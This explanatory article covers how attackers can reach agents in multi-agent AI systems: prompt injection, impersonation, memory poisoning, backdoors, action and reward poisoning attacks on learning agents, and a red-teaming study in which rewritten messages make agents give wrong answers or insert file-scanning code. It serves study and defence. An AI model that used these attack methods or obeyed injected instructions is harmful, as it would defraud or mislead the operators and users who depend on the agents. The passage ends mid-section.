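# What access attackers can have to other agents' actions in multi-agent AI systems

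## How an agent's action is produced and where an attacker can reach it

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts towards a goal. Many agents today run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A multi-agent system contains several agents whose outputs affect one another or a shared environment. An attacker can sometimes change what one of these agents does without direct access to it, through a false message from another agent or a doctored web page that the agent will read.

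A language model on its own only produces text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the loop that turns it into an agent. Software sends the model a prompt and uses the output, for example to choose a function and fill in its inputs. It then runs the function and puts the result into the model's next prompt. The agent's request in this loop is a tool call, a structured request that makes other software act, such as by sending mail or running code. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) dates the modern form of tool calls to 2023, when models gained a consistent, machine-readable way to call outside software. Shared protocols followed, some for connecting agents to tools and others for connecting them to each other.

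When several agents share a task, one often acts as the manager agent, or orchestrator, which splits the task, delegates the parts and combines the answers. Agents can also communicate without going through a manager. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes broadcast systems from peer-to-peer ones. In a broadcast system, an attacker can reach every agent at once with a single false message.

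For example, a company might use three agents to process its suppliers' invoices. A reader agent summarises suppliers' emails. A manager agent compares the summaries with the company's orders and decides what to pay. A payment agent has access to the bank and makes the transfers the manager requests. One supplier sends an invoice for $4,000, and an attacker wants to redirect the payment to a different account.

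### One payment from start to finish

The action begins with the reader's input, which consists of a system prompt (standing instructions from its developer), a request to summarise new mail, and the supplier's email. Software joins these into one sequence of text before the model processes it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out that only special markers distinguish the developer's instructions from outside content, and that nothing in the model's architecture keeps them apart. Any outsider can write to this input by sending an email. Someone who has broken into the mailbox can also read the invoices and alter genuine ones before the reader opens them.

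Next, the model produces some reasoning and then a decision about what to do. An attacker who can edit the system prompt or swap the model can strongly influence this decision. An attacker who can only read the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can't change the decision but can test in advance which emails would lead to which summaries.

The reader then sends its summary to the manager. An attacker on that channel can read the company's prices and rewrite the summary (message interception) while both agents work as their developers intended. An attacker who runs the reader can change the summary just as freely without access to the channel. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes another route, impersonation. If the payment agent cannot check who sent a message, an attacker can send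 it an order in the manager's name. Impersonation is a bigger problem when the agents belong to different firms, because no common authority verifies their identities. Each firm also keeps its own logs, so if the supplier used an agent too, and that agent passed on a false account number, the company would struggle to trace the error to its origin.

Once the manager approves the invoice, the payment agent writes a tool call that names the transfer function and gives an amount and an account number. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model often sees descriptions of the available tools before using any, so whoever writes the descriptions can influence which tool it chooses. An attacker's reach also depends on the agent's permissions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) separates tools that only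 read data from tools that can change it, and tools that serve one user from tools that reach the whole system. If the company follows least privilege, giving each agent only the permissions its own task needs, the reader agent can only read mail and send summaries. An attacker who controls it cannot call the transfer function and has to get the false account number past the manager.

An agent's choice of action is separate from its execution. The bank's software receives the tool call and moves the money. An attacker who intercepts the call before it reaches the bank can change the account number (action replacement) without misleading any model. The company can also use software to check, delay or block the payment before the money moves.

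The bank's software returns a result, which enters the payment agent's next prompt as feedback. An attacker who controls the transfer tool could report that a successful payment had failed, and the agent might well pay again. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) observes that systems typically feed tool output back to the model without marking how much to trust it.

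The agents may also have memory, of which Chu lists four kinds: the current conversation, a store that lasts for one session, a long-term store, and learned patterns of tool use. Read access to the long-term store could reveal what the company buys and at what price. Write access is worse, because if an attacker stores a false account number for a supplier, later payments to that supplier may go to the wrong account long after the attacker has left. Chu explains that such attacks are hard to notice because the write and the later read each look ordinary, and no single session contains evidence of both.

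An attack can therefore start far from the harm it causes. Jing and colleagues identify five boundaries where control can fail: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, agent and agent, and the whole system and its environment. They classify an attack by the earliest boundary that fails and treat later failures as propagation. For example, a fraudulent email enters from the environment. The reader passes its content to the manager in a summary, which no longer looks like an email from a stranger, and the company loses money at the bank.

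### Goal, access and knowledge

A threat model specifies an attacker's goal, access (what the attacker can read, change, send or run) and knowledge of the system. The terms vary between papers. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, uses goal, background knowledge and capabilities, while Chu adds persistence, which is whether the attacker tries once or keeps attacking.

Vassilev and colleagues group attackers' goals by the property under attack. An attacker might want to stop the company's payments (availability), misdirect them (integrity) or learn its prices (privacy). An attack is targeted if it aims at one chosen outcome, such as a transfer to the attacker's account, and untargeted if any wrong outcome will do, such as a payment to an unrelated third party.

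A white-box attacker knows everything relevant, including the model's weights and architecture and the prompts around it. A black-box attacker has no knowledge of the internals but may still be able to send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attackers fall between the two. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and say that researchers analyse white-box attackers mainly to test a system against the worst case. White-box knowledge can extend to the defences, which allows the attacker to design or tune an attack against the particular defence in place, known as an adaptive attack.

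Many papers write "white-box access" when they mean that the attacker can inspect the model. Inspection gives no power over a running system. A person who knows every weight in the payment agent, but has no way to put anything in front of it or between it and the bank, cannot change a single transfer. Access and knowledge vary independently, as the purchasing system shows:

| | Knows almost nothing about the system | Knows the models and the prompts |
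|---|---|---|
| **Can only email the reader** | A stranger sends a false invoice and hopes | A former developer rebuilds the system at home and tries out emails before sending one |
| **Runs the reader** | An intruder can write any summary but must guess what the manager will accept | An insider can write any summary and can test which ones the manager will accept |

Published threat models vary either the attacker's access or its knowledge, but not both. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026), the attacker always controls one or more agents that report to a manager. It can make them send any response, and can coordinate their responses if there are several. The paper varies whether the attacker knows the honest agents' responses and which language model the manager runs on. Assuming more knowledge than a real attacker would have gives an upper bound on the threat. *Governance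 Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) always assumes black-box knowledge and varies access, from putting content into agents' inputs to poisoning a shared knowledge base or publishing a malicious plug-in.

Hofer and colleagues separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the specific situation, such as the user's exact task and the names of the files involved. A real supplier, unlike a stranger, knows that its invoice is due and what it is for. The model may be easier to learn about. If the company uses a model whose weights are public, an attacker can download it and have full knowledge of it, even with the weakest access in the table.

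### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent obeys as an instruction, although the text came from a source with no authority to give one. Vassilev and colleagues attribute it to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when a third party plants it in material that the agent will retrieve. The user is often the victim of an indirect injection.

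Chu describes the failure in terms of rank. An agent should give most weight to its developer, then to the operator who deploys it, then to the user, and least to the environment, but most implementations treat text from the environment as trustworthy. In a multi-agent system, the text may also gain rank when one agent passes it to another. If the reader copies a planted instruction into its summary, the manager receives it from another agent in the same company rather than from the environment.

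Prompt injection is easily confused with jailbreaking and deception. Jailbreaking is an attempt, typically by the user, to make a model produce content that its developer has prohibited. Deception works by making the reader believe a false statement. For example, an email that falsely announces new bank details might fool a human clerk as easily as an agent. The email becomes an injection when it contains a command and the reader carries it out. The distinction matters for defence because a filter that removed every command from incoming mail would still let false statements through.

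### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. If 20 out of 100 emails lead to a transfer to the wrong account, the rate is 20%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as an estimate of an underlying probability that depends on the threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, and the attacker's conditions, including resources and information. Two rates support a conclusion about safety if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test measures its own probability well. The paper gives the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one, a mismatch that adding patients would not fix.

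Attack success rates also can't be compared directly when the attackers had different access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reader repeats a false account number in half of its summaries, the manager approves 40% of the summaries containing one, and the payment agent always carries out what the manager approves. An attacker who can only send email succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. An attacker who controls the reader can put the false number in every summary and succeeds with probability 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. Two teams testing this same system could therefore report 20% and 40% if one could only send email and the other controlled the reader. Because everything else stayed the same, the difference measures how much controlling the reader helps an attacker. It isn't evidence that the first team tested a system twice as safe or that the second team had a better technique.

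The measured success rate also depends on whether testers calculate it per attempt or per campaign. An attacker with a 20% chance per email has a 67% chance of at least one success in five independent tries (1 − 0.8⁵). The rate also depends on whether testers count a success when the manager says it will pay or only when the money has moved. Hofer and colleagues use the stricter test, which checks the state of the environment afterwards.

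Surveys often ignore differences in the access that attacks require. Ferrag and colleagues put eight published attack success rates in one table, from at least 50% for an adaptive form of indirect prompt injection to 100% for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in advance and activated by a trigger. The injection requires only text that an agent will read, whereas the backdoor requires earlier tampering, so the order of the rows is of little use to a buyer of such systems. Vassilev and colleagues call results in the field "routinely incomparable", and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds that small evaluations leave wide margins of error even where the comparison is otherwise sound.

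### Attacks during training and attacks during use

The attacks in the purchasing example so far happen while the agents are at work, and the influence of such an attack ends with the session unless something stores it. An attacker can also change what an agent learns during training, which Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning. This requires control over part of the training data, the model's parameters or the training code. If the company trained its reader further on old correspondence, an attacker who had slipped doctored examples into that correspondence could teach the reader to leave out any mention of changed bank details whenever a certain phrase appeared. On the day of the theft, the attacker would only need to be able to send an email containing the phrase. Long-term memory falls between the two cases, because a false entry alters later behaviour while the model's weights stay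 the same. The company could find and delete such an entry by auditing the memory, but the audit would not reveal a behaviour trained into the weights.

Some agents learn by trial and error instead of being built on language models, and research on attacks against them uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The state is the situation at a given moment, here the open invoices and the bank balance. The action is what the agent does in that state, such as paying an invoice or holding it back. The reward is a number that scores the result, perhaps +1 for a correct payment and −10 for a wrong one. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward over time. An attacker can falsify the agent's view of the state, replace the action before the environment receives it, or tamper with the reward. If the attacker replaces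 an action during training, the wrong action is carried out, and the agent also credits the resulting reward to the action it had chosen, which never took place.

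## An attacker who replaces actions before they are carried out

An attacker who replaces an agent's actions during training also corrupts what the agent learns from them. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far an attacker can exploit this when several agents learn at once. Their attacker sits between the agents and the environment and sees every state, action and reward. It can replace any agent's action before the environment receives it (action poisoning) and change any reward before the agent receives it (reward poisoning). The agents do not know that anyone is interfering. Few attackers could have more access without running the agents themselves, but replacing actions alone is sometimes not enough for the attack to succeed.

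### Markov games, equilibrium and regret

Liu and Lai model the agents as players in a Markov game. At each step, all the agents see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. Their combined choices, called the joint action, determine each agent's reward (between 0 and 1) and the probability of each possible next state. Rewards can differ between agents, so the model covers rivals as well as teammates. Each episode lasts a fixed number of steps, H, after which the game restarts, so K episodes take T = K × H steps.

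In one of the paper's test games, three robots collect empty cans in a city. A robot with a charged battery can wait, for an average reward of 0.4, or search. Robots that search get 0.2 each and split a further 0.9 between them, so each gets 0.5 if all three search. Searching may also drain the battery, with probability 0.3 by day and 0.7 by night. A robot's best choice depends on what the other two do.

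For this reason, agents in a Markov game try to learn an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can earn more reward by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Liu and Lai's results also cover two looser kinds of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal.

An agent's regret is how much more reward it would have earned by following the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, if the other agents had behaved the same way. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. For example, if regret equals √T, it is 1,000 after a million steps and 2,000 after four million, so the average regret per step keeps falling. Sublinear regret is a standard mark of a good learning algorithm, and the attacks below depend on it.

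### Attack cost and attack loss

The attacker has a target policy, which specifies an action for every agent in every state. The attack loss is the number of times an agent chooses a different action. The attack cost is the number of actions the attacker replaces plus the total size of its changes to rewards. Both are totals over all agents and steps, so two agents that deviate from the policy in the same step add 2 to the loss.

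Liu and Lai call an attack successful if the loss grows more slowly than T, and efficient and successful if the cost does too. If an efficient and successful attack runs long enough, the agents choose the target actions almost all the time and the attacker hardly ever has to intervene.

Liu and Lai's attacker wants the agents to adopt the target policy, so the loss depends on the actions the agents choose, not the ones the environment receives. An attacker who overwrote every action with the target action would control the environment from the first step, but would still fail if the agents kept choosing other actions.

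### Why replacing actions can fail

*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) had earlier studied the same attacker with a single agent. It starts with an obvious attack that swaps the best action and the target action. When the agent chooses the target action, the attacker executes the best action instead, so the agent sees a high reward and learns to choose the target. This attack has two drawbacks: the attacker has to intervene every time the agent chooses the target, and the agent still earns its full reward.

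The attacker can intervene less by leaving the target action alone and punishing every other choice. In the 2021 paper's "α-portion" attack, the attacker replaces any other action with the worst available one with a set probability, and otherwise with the target action. This makes the target look best to the agent, so the attacker has fewer actions to replace as the agent learns to choose it. The attack only works if the target isn't itself the worst action, since the attacker would then have nothing worse to substitute.

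Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, call the same access "executor poisoning". They point out that an attacker could get the same effect by editing the agent's stored record of its actions, but the agent would easily notice because it knows what it chose. Replacing the action on its way to the environment leaves that record unchanged.

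An attacker who can only replace actions is more limited when there are several agents. Liu and Lai (2023, Theorem 1) prove that for some games and some targets, no such attack is both efficient and successful, even if the attacker knows everything about the game. The proof uses a one-step game for two agents. Each earns 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does, and 0.1 if both defect. The attacker wants both to defect.

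The attacker can only turn one joint action into another, so the agents will still receive a reward of at least 0.1 whatever they choose. For the agents to settle on defecting, the reward for mutual defection must exceed that of some alternative by a clear margin, ε. It must therefore appear to be more than 0.1 + ε, when it is really 0.1. The attacker can only make up the difference by replacing mutual defection with a higher-reward joint action at least a fraction ε of the time. With ε = 0.05, this would take about 50,000 replacements in a million steps and 100,000 in two million. The number of replacements grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, so the attack isn't efficient.

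Theorem 1 doesn't show how common such games are. It also covers only attacks based on the current state and actions, and leaves open whether an attacker who used the whole history could do better.

### The d-portion attack

Replacing actions does work for targets that satisfy what Liu and Lai call Condition 1. In every state and at every step, there must be some joint action that is worse than the target for every agent. More exactly, there must be a joint action a such that

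V_i(s) > Q_i(s, a) for every agent i,

where V_i(s) is agent i's expected total reward if everyone follows the target policy from state s, and Q_i(s, a) is its expected total if the agents first take joint action a and follow the target policy afterwards.

Condition 1 is hard to meet because it must hold for every agent. If two agents are pure rivals, so that one's gain is always the other's loss, no outcome can be worse for both, and the condition never holds. Agents with shared interests are easier to attack this way because the same outcome can be worse for all of them.

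If Condition 1 holds, the attacker can use the d-portion attack. The attacker changes nothing when all the agents choose their target actions. Otherwise, it replaces the whole joint action with either the target joint action or the bad joint action from Condition 1. If n of the m agents chose their target action, the attacker uses the target joint action with probability d/m, where d = m/2 + n/2. With two agents, the environment receives the target joint action with probability 1/2 if neither chose its target action, 3/4 if one did, and 1 if both did.

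Suppose the attacker in the game above wants the first agent to cooperate and the second to defect, which pays each of them 0.5. The attacker uses mutual defection, which pays each agent 0.1, as the punishment. If neither agent follows the target, each earns on average 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. If one follows it, each earns 0.4, and if both do, each earns 0.5. Switching to the target therefore gains an agent 0.1, whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation pays 1 without the attack but only 0.4 under it, because one of the two agents is off target and the environment never receives the pair of actions they chose. The agents lose half of their possible reward and have no evidence of the loss.

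Theorem 3 generalises this. Under the d-portion attack, the target is an equilibrium from every agent's point of view, and it is the only one if the agents can reach every state at every step while following it. Theorem 4 bounds the loss and cost, but it also assumes that the bad joint action is worse than the target by some gap at each step. The smallest gap at any step must be at least the sum of the largest gaps at all later steps. In a ten-step game, the gap at the first step would have to be at least 256 times the gap at the last. Total reward in that game can't exceed 10, so the last gap could be at most about 0.04, and a small gap makes the bound weak. The attacker also has to know the whole game to work out which joint action to use as the punishment.

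### Replacing the reward as well

Theorem 2 shows that, for some games and targets, an attacker who can only change rewards also can't be both efficient and successful if the altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1. Without that limit, the attacker could punish agents for straying from the target with a huge negative reward, but the agents' operator would easily notice a reward so far outside the normal range.

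The proof uses a two-step game in which mutual defection usually leads to a poor state and anything else usually leads to a good one. The attacker wants the agents to defect throughout. To hide how much better the other path is, it would have to make the reward for the first defection in every episode appear to be at least 0.48, when it is really 0.2. Changing rewards does work if the game's rewards are already close together. When an agent strays from the behavior the attacker wants, the paper's η-gap attack lowers its reward by enough to outweigh anything it might gain later. In a long game, this requires the rewards to be very close. With ten steps, a target reward of 0.5 and a margin of η = 0.05, average rewards anywhere in the game could differ by at most 0.05.

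The mixed attack combines the two kinds of access and is simpler than either. If an agent chooses any action other than its target action, the attacker replaces it with the target action and sets the agent's reward to zero. Otherwise the attacker does nothing. The environment therefore always receives the target joint action, so an agent's choice affects only its own reward and not the next state. That reward is positive for the target action and zero for any other.

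This solves the attacker's problem in the game from Theorem 1. Mutual defection gives each agent a reward of only 0.1, but that is now the highest reward an agent sees. The attacker needs to know only the target policy, not the game or the agents' learning algorithms. The attack requires a target policy that gives every agent a positive reward in every state, and Theorem 7 shows that this policy is then the only equilibrium.

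The bounds in Theorem 8 follow from a short argument. Let R be the bound on each agent's regret and R_min the smallest average reward that the target policy pays any agent. Each time an agent strays, it misses at least R_min. An agent whose regret is at most R can therefore stray at most R/R_min times, and m agents at most mR/R_min times. Each time, the attacker pays 1 for the replaced action and at most 1 for the changed reward, so the cost is at most twice the loss. (These are bounds on expected values.)

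For example, if two agents each have a regret of 1,000 over a million steps, and the target actions always give each agent a reward of at least 0.5, then each agent deviates from the target at most 1,000/0.5 = 2,000 times. The loss is therefore at most 4,000 and the cost at most 8,000, and at most 0.2% of the agents' two million choices differ from the target. If regret grows as √T, this last bound falls to 0.1% after four million steps. If the minimum reward is 0.05 instead of 0.5, all these bounds are ten times higher.

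| | d-portion attack | η-gap attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the attacker changes** | Actions | Rewards | Both |
| **What it must know** | The whole game | The whole game | The target policy |
| **When it works** | Some joint action is worse than the target for every agent | Rewards are close together | The target always pays every agent something |
| **Bound on loss** | 2m²R/Δ | mR/η | mR/R_min |
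| **Bound on cost** | 2m³R/Δ | m²R/η | 2mR/R_min |

(Δ is the smallest gap between the target and the bad joint action.)

All of these bounds are proportional to the agents' regret, so attacking agents that learn faster takes less interference. Agents using any algorithm with sublinear regret are vulnerable. A company could not protect its agents by choosing a better algorithm of this kind, because the algorithm would be working correctly on false data.

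Counting every intervention equally understates how hard the attack is, though, because in practice a single intervention that someone notices could end it. In the robot game, every action has an average reward of at least 0.2, so a run of rewards of exactly zero would look odd to anyone who plotted them.

### When the attacker has no target policy

In Liu and Lai's black-box setting, the attacker has a reward of its own, such as the first robot's earnings, which it observes after each step. It does not know the game and has no target policy, so it first has to find out which behaviour would earn it the most reward.

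The attacker does this in an exploration phase, when it replaces the agents' actions with the ones it wants to test. For each state and joint action, it keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of its own future reward. It tries the joint actions with the highest optimistic estimates, updates both estimates from the results, and finally selects the policy for which the two estimates were closest. During this phase, it gives every agent a reward of 1 whatever the agent chose, so the agents can't learn which choices are better. It then switches to the mixed attack, with the selected policy as the target.

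A longer exploration phase finds a better target but uses up more episodes. Theorem 9 quantifies this trade-off for agents that use V-learning, an algorithm in which each agent learns separately. If exploration takes K^(2/3) of the K episodes, the attack loss (the reward the attacker misses) and the attack cost both grow no faster than K^(2/3). With a million episodes, exploration would take about 10,000, or 1% of them.

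To use this rule, the attacker has to know in advance roughly how long training will last. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) similarly notes that in an earlier two-phase attack, it is hard to decide when to stop exploring. The number of joint actions is a bigger obstacle. Three robots with two actions each have only 8 joint actions, but twenty agents with five actions each would have about 95 trillion, too many for the attacker to try.

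Liu and Lai ran the attacks in simulation for ten million episodes. In a two-agent game where the target violated both sets of conditions, the cost and loss of the mixed attack grew sublinearly in T, while those of the d-portion and η-gap attacks grew linearly. When the target satisfied the conditions, all three attacks worked. In the robot game, the black-box attack did nearly as well as one that had the target policy from the start. These results are consistent with the theorems, but the simulations had only two or three agents and at most eight states, and they included no defence.

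### Training agents to withstand replaced actions

The best-known defence prepares an agent for replaced actions by including them in its training. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, train the agent alongside an adversary that takes over with probability α at each step. If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, and π̄(a|s) is the same for the adversary, the environment receives action a with probability

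(1 − α) π(a|s) + α π̄(a|s).

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward against the worst possible adversary. Suppose a robot can take a short path along a ledge, worth 10 points, or a longer path inland, worth 8. An adversary who took over on the ledge would push the robot off, for −100 points, but inland could only prevent it from earning the 8 points. If the adversary has one chance to take over, with probability α = 0.1, the ledge is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 and the inland path 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The robot therefore learns to take the inland path and, more generally, to avoid places where one wrong action would be disastrous.

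The paper also has a version for actions that are quantities, such as a steering angle. In this version, the environment receives a weighted average, (1 − α) times the agent's action plus α times the adversary's. With α = 0.1, if the agent steers 90 degrees right and the adversary steers 90 degrees left, the resulting turn is 72 degrees right.

Tessler and colleagues tested both versions on simulated walking robots and similar tasks. They changed the robots' mass and replaced some of the chosen actions with random ones. In most tasks, the agents did better than ordinary ones, even with no disturbance. One exception was pole balancing, where the probabilistic version did worse. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a strong adversary may have kept the agent from ever learning the task.

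Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, showed that an agent can learn the best policy of the probabilistic kind from about as much data as ordinary learning needs. They say such a policy is useful for everyday problems, such as a motor failing or a patient forgetting to take the recommended medicine.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, retested the two versions of the 2019 method and found large losses in performance in some tasks. With no attack, the better of the two scored 705 on a simulated four-legged robot, where an ordinary agent scored 5,548. By contrast, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reports that training against replaced actions improves resilience without harming normal performance. Nie and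 colleagues were promoting a rival method and used a different base algorithm from the 2019 paper, so their comparison may be somewhat harsh. Even so, such a large gap in scores means the 2019 gains do not carry over automatically to new settings.

The paper's method trains the agent without a separate adversary. The agent learns both an ordinary estimate of future reward and a pessimistic one, which assumes that every later action will be changed in the worst possible way within a fixed limit. It uses both estimates to improve its policy. On the four-legged robot, this agent scored 6,228 without an attack and 2,853 under the strongest attack, compared with 719 for the ordinary agent. Across four tasks, the strongest attack still reduced its score by between 54% and 75%, even though the attacker could only change each action slightly and not replace it.

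None of these methods addresses Liu and Lai's attacker, who is present during training. They all assume that the agent trains without an attacker and meets one afterwards. The probability α also describes this attacker poorly, because the defence assumes that the adversary's chance of taking over is the same whatever the agent chooses. In the worked example, the mixed attack replaces at most 0.2% of all actions, far below α = 0.1, but it replaces every action that departs from the target. Liu and Lai mention several defences for agents that learn from corrupted data, but these are all for single agents, and they leave the multi-agent case to future work.

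Tests on groups of trained agents suggest that a defence against one kind of interference may not help with another. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran more than 82,000 experiments on robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. They mixed random or hostile actions into the agents' choices, at a rate of 10% for all agents or 20% for one. Policies that withstood altered actions across the whole group could still fail when a single agent received false observations. Better choices of ordinary training settings improved robustness by about 35% on average, with no special defence.

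*SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) describes an attacker that first distorts what some agents observe and then adjusts the actions they choose in response. The attacker uses the agents' own networks to find the most harmful changes. In a simulated chase, the combined attack did more damage than either part alone and got past defences designed for one or the other, including one that trains each agent on the assumption that its teammates' actions may turn hostile.

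### Who could have this access

Liu and Lai (2021) argue that the attack is practical because the attacker "only needs to hijack the communication between the environment and the agent". How difficult this is depends on the system.

The most literal case is a compromised actuator, the part of a machine that carries out its commands. Sun and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds force to a steering wheel, so that a car told to turn 90 degrees turns 100. An attacker who controls one car's steering can cause a crash, but can't see what other cars choose or alter their rewards, and so has far less access than the d-portion or mixed attack needs.

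A tool gateway, which passes on many agents' tool calls and returns the results, is a closer match. In the purchasing system, an intruder in a gateway between the payment agent and the bank could change the account number and then report that the payment went to the supplier. An intruder in the middleware that carries commands to a fleet of robots would be in a similar position. In both cases the attacker may still be unable to set rewards, because the training software often calculates them from its own observations. The attacker would then have to falsify those observations.

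The supplier of a training simulator has all the access that Liu and Lai's model gives the attacker. The simulator receives every action, determines what happens next and often calculates the reward. A company that trained its agents in an untrustworthy supplier's simulator would enable that supplier to carry out the mixed attack without breaking into anything.

Most attackers in these positions have easier options than teaching agents a policy. An intruder in the gateway who wants money can redirect a payment by replacing one action, and doesn't need the payment agent to learn anything. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can block the calls. Many agents built on language models don't update their weights from the results of their tool calls, so an attacker couldn't train them this way. Teaching agents a policy makes sense mainly when the attacker can reach them during training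 but not afterwards. If the company stops training once its agents perform well, they will keep following the target policy after the attacker has gone. If they go on learning from honest data, they may discover that other actions earn more reward.

Some attacks need much less access. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an adversary who can distort the agents' observations, but can't see or change their actions, can attack a cooperating team effectively.

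The attacks in Liu and Lai's papers that replace actions rely on the agents not finding out which action the environment received. A company can prevent or detect these replacements without changing how its agents learn. If the payment agent signs each transfer order and the bank rejects orders with invalid signatures, an intruder in the gateway can block a payment but can't alter it. The company can also compare the agent's log with a statement obtained directly from the bank, which would expose the first replaced action. For a robot, a separate sensor that measures what the motor did could also expose replaced actions. These checks fail if the attacker controls the agent's signing key or the source of the independent record. They don't protect against the η-gap attack, which changes only rewards, or against a simulator that gives false reports, because all the evidence comes from the simulator.

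## An attacker who rewrites messages between agents

An attacker who rewrites messages has less power than one who replaces actions, because the environment carries out whatever action it receives, while a message has an effect only if an agent acts on it. In the purchasing system, an intruder on the channel between the reader and the manager can change what the manager reads, but the manager still decides whether to pay. The attack works only if an honest agent acts on the altered message and no later agent corrects the result.

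### The Agent-in-the-Middle attack

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such an attack succeeds. The attacker controls the messages sent to one agent, the victim, but can't alter the victim itself, the other agents, the messages those agents send each other, or any tool or database. It knows what task the agents are working on, but not which models they run on or how they are connected.

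The attacker has its own language model with a fixed malicious goal. Whenever another agent writes to the victim, this model reads the message to judge how well its previous instruction worked. It then writes a new instruction that fits the victim's role. The victim receives this instruction, and its reply goes to the other agents as usual. For example, the manager might ask the reader whether a supplier has really changed its bank account. If the reader answers that it hasn't, the attacker can change the answer to a confirmation before it reaches the manager.

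He and colleagues built their test systems with AutoGen and Camel, two frameworks for agents that work by conversation. All the agents, including the attacker's, ran on GPT-4o. They answered multiple-choice biology and physics questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and solved short programming problems from HumanEval and MBPP. The agents were connected in four ways:

- **Chain:** three agents pass the work along, and the last one submits the answer.
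- **Tree:** two pairs of agents discuss the task, each pair reports to a parent, and the two parents settle the answer.
- **Complete:** three agents debate freely, and a separate model reads the discussion and decides.
- **Random:** four agents debate over links that change with each task, and a separate model decides.

The attacker tried either to make the system refuse to help or to achieve a targeted goal. On the multiple-choice questions, the targeted goal was to move the answer four letters along the alphabet, so that A became E. On the programming problems, it was to add a function, presented as a safety check, that scans the names of the user's files.

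On biology questions in AutoGen, the targeted attack succeeded 93.1% of the time in the chain but 40.7% in the tree. In a chain, the last agent depends entirely on what the victim passes on. In the tree, the victim was one of four agents at the lower level, and the attacker lost its influence once the victim and its partner had reported to their parent agent.

The attacker's position mattered as much as the structure. When He and colleagues moved the attack from a lower agent in the tree to a parent, the success rate rose from 40.7% to 67.4%. In the complete structure, it rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the victim spoke third instead of second, which left the others no chance to object. By the same logic, the purchasing company should protect messages to the manager more carefully than messages to the reader.

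Revising instructions probably contributed little to the highest figures. In a three-agent chain, the victim receives only one message from its predecessor, so the attacker has no earlier instruction to improve on.

### Why added code passes more easily than a changed answer

The structure made little difference when the attacker wanted to insert code. On HumanEval in AutoGen, the attack succeeded 95.2% of the time in the chain and 90.4% in the tree. He et al. suggest that the extra function doesn't interfere with the program the agents were asked to write. The program still solves the problem, so an agent that checks it against the task finds nothing wrong. A changed answer, by contrast, contradicts what the other agents have worked out themselves.

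The choice of goal widened this gap. MMLU questions have four options, A to D, so shifting the answer by four letters always gives a letter that isn't an option. An attacker who wanted a different valid answer might have succeeded more often. For the code attack, He and colleagues also counted an attempt as successful when the function appeared in the output, whether or not anyone would have run it.

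The wording of the attacker's messages also made a large difference. The main results come from the most persuasive of three versions, which claimed expertise, offered evidence and made non-negotiable demands. With the least persuasive version, the attack's success rate on biology questions in the AutoGen tree fell from 40.7% to 19.5%.

The code attack's success rate differed widely between two ready-made systems for writing software, MetaGPT and ChatDev. MetaGPT passes work along a chain of agents with roles such as architect and engineer, and has no step for catching errors. The attack succeeded there at least 75% of the time, whichever agent was the victim. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer, but it succeeded in 45% to 69% of attempts through the agents that took part in the coding. ChatDev specifies the goal and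 expected output of each phase, which leaves less room for an irrelevant instruction in the early phases.

### Attempts to reproduce the results

The paper's exact figures are somewhat uncertain because it reports some of them inconsistently. Its results for Camel in the tree and complete structures are swapped from one table to the next. It also gives two different success rates, 43.9% and 57.9%, for what appears to be the same test with GPT-4o on both sides.

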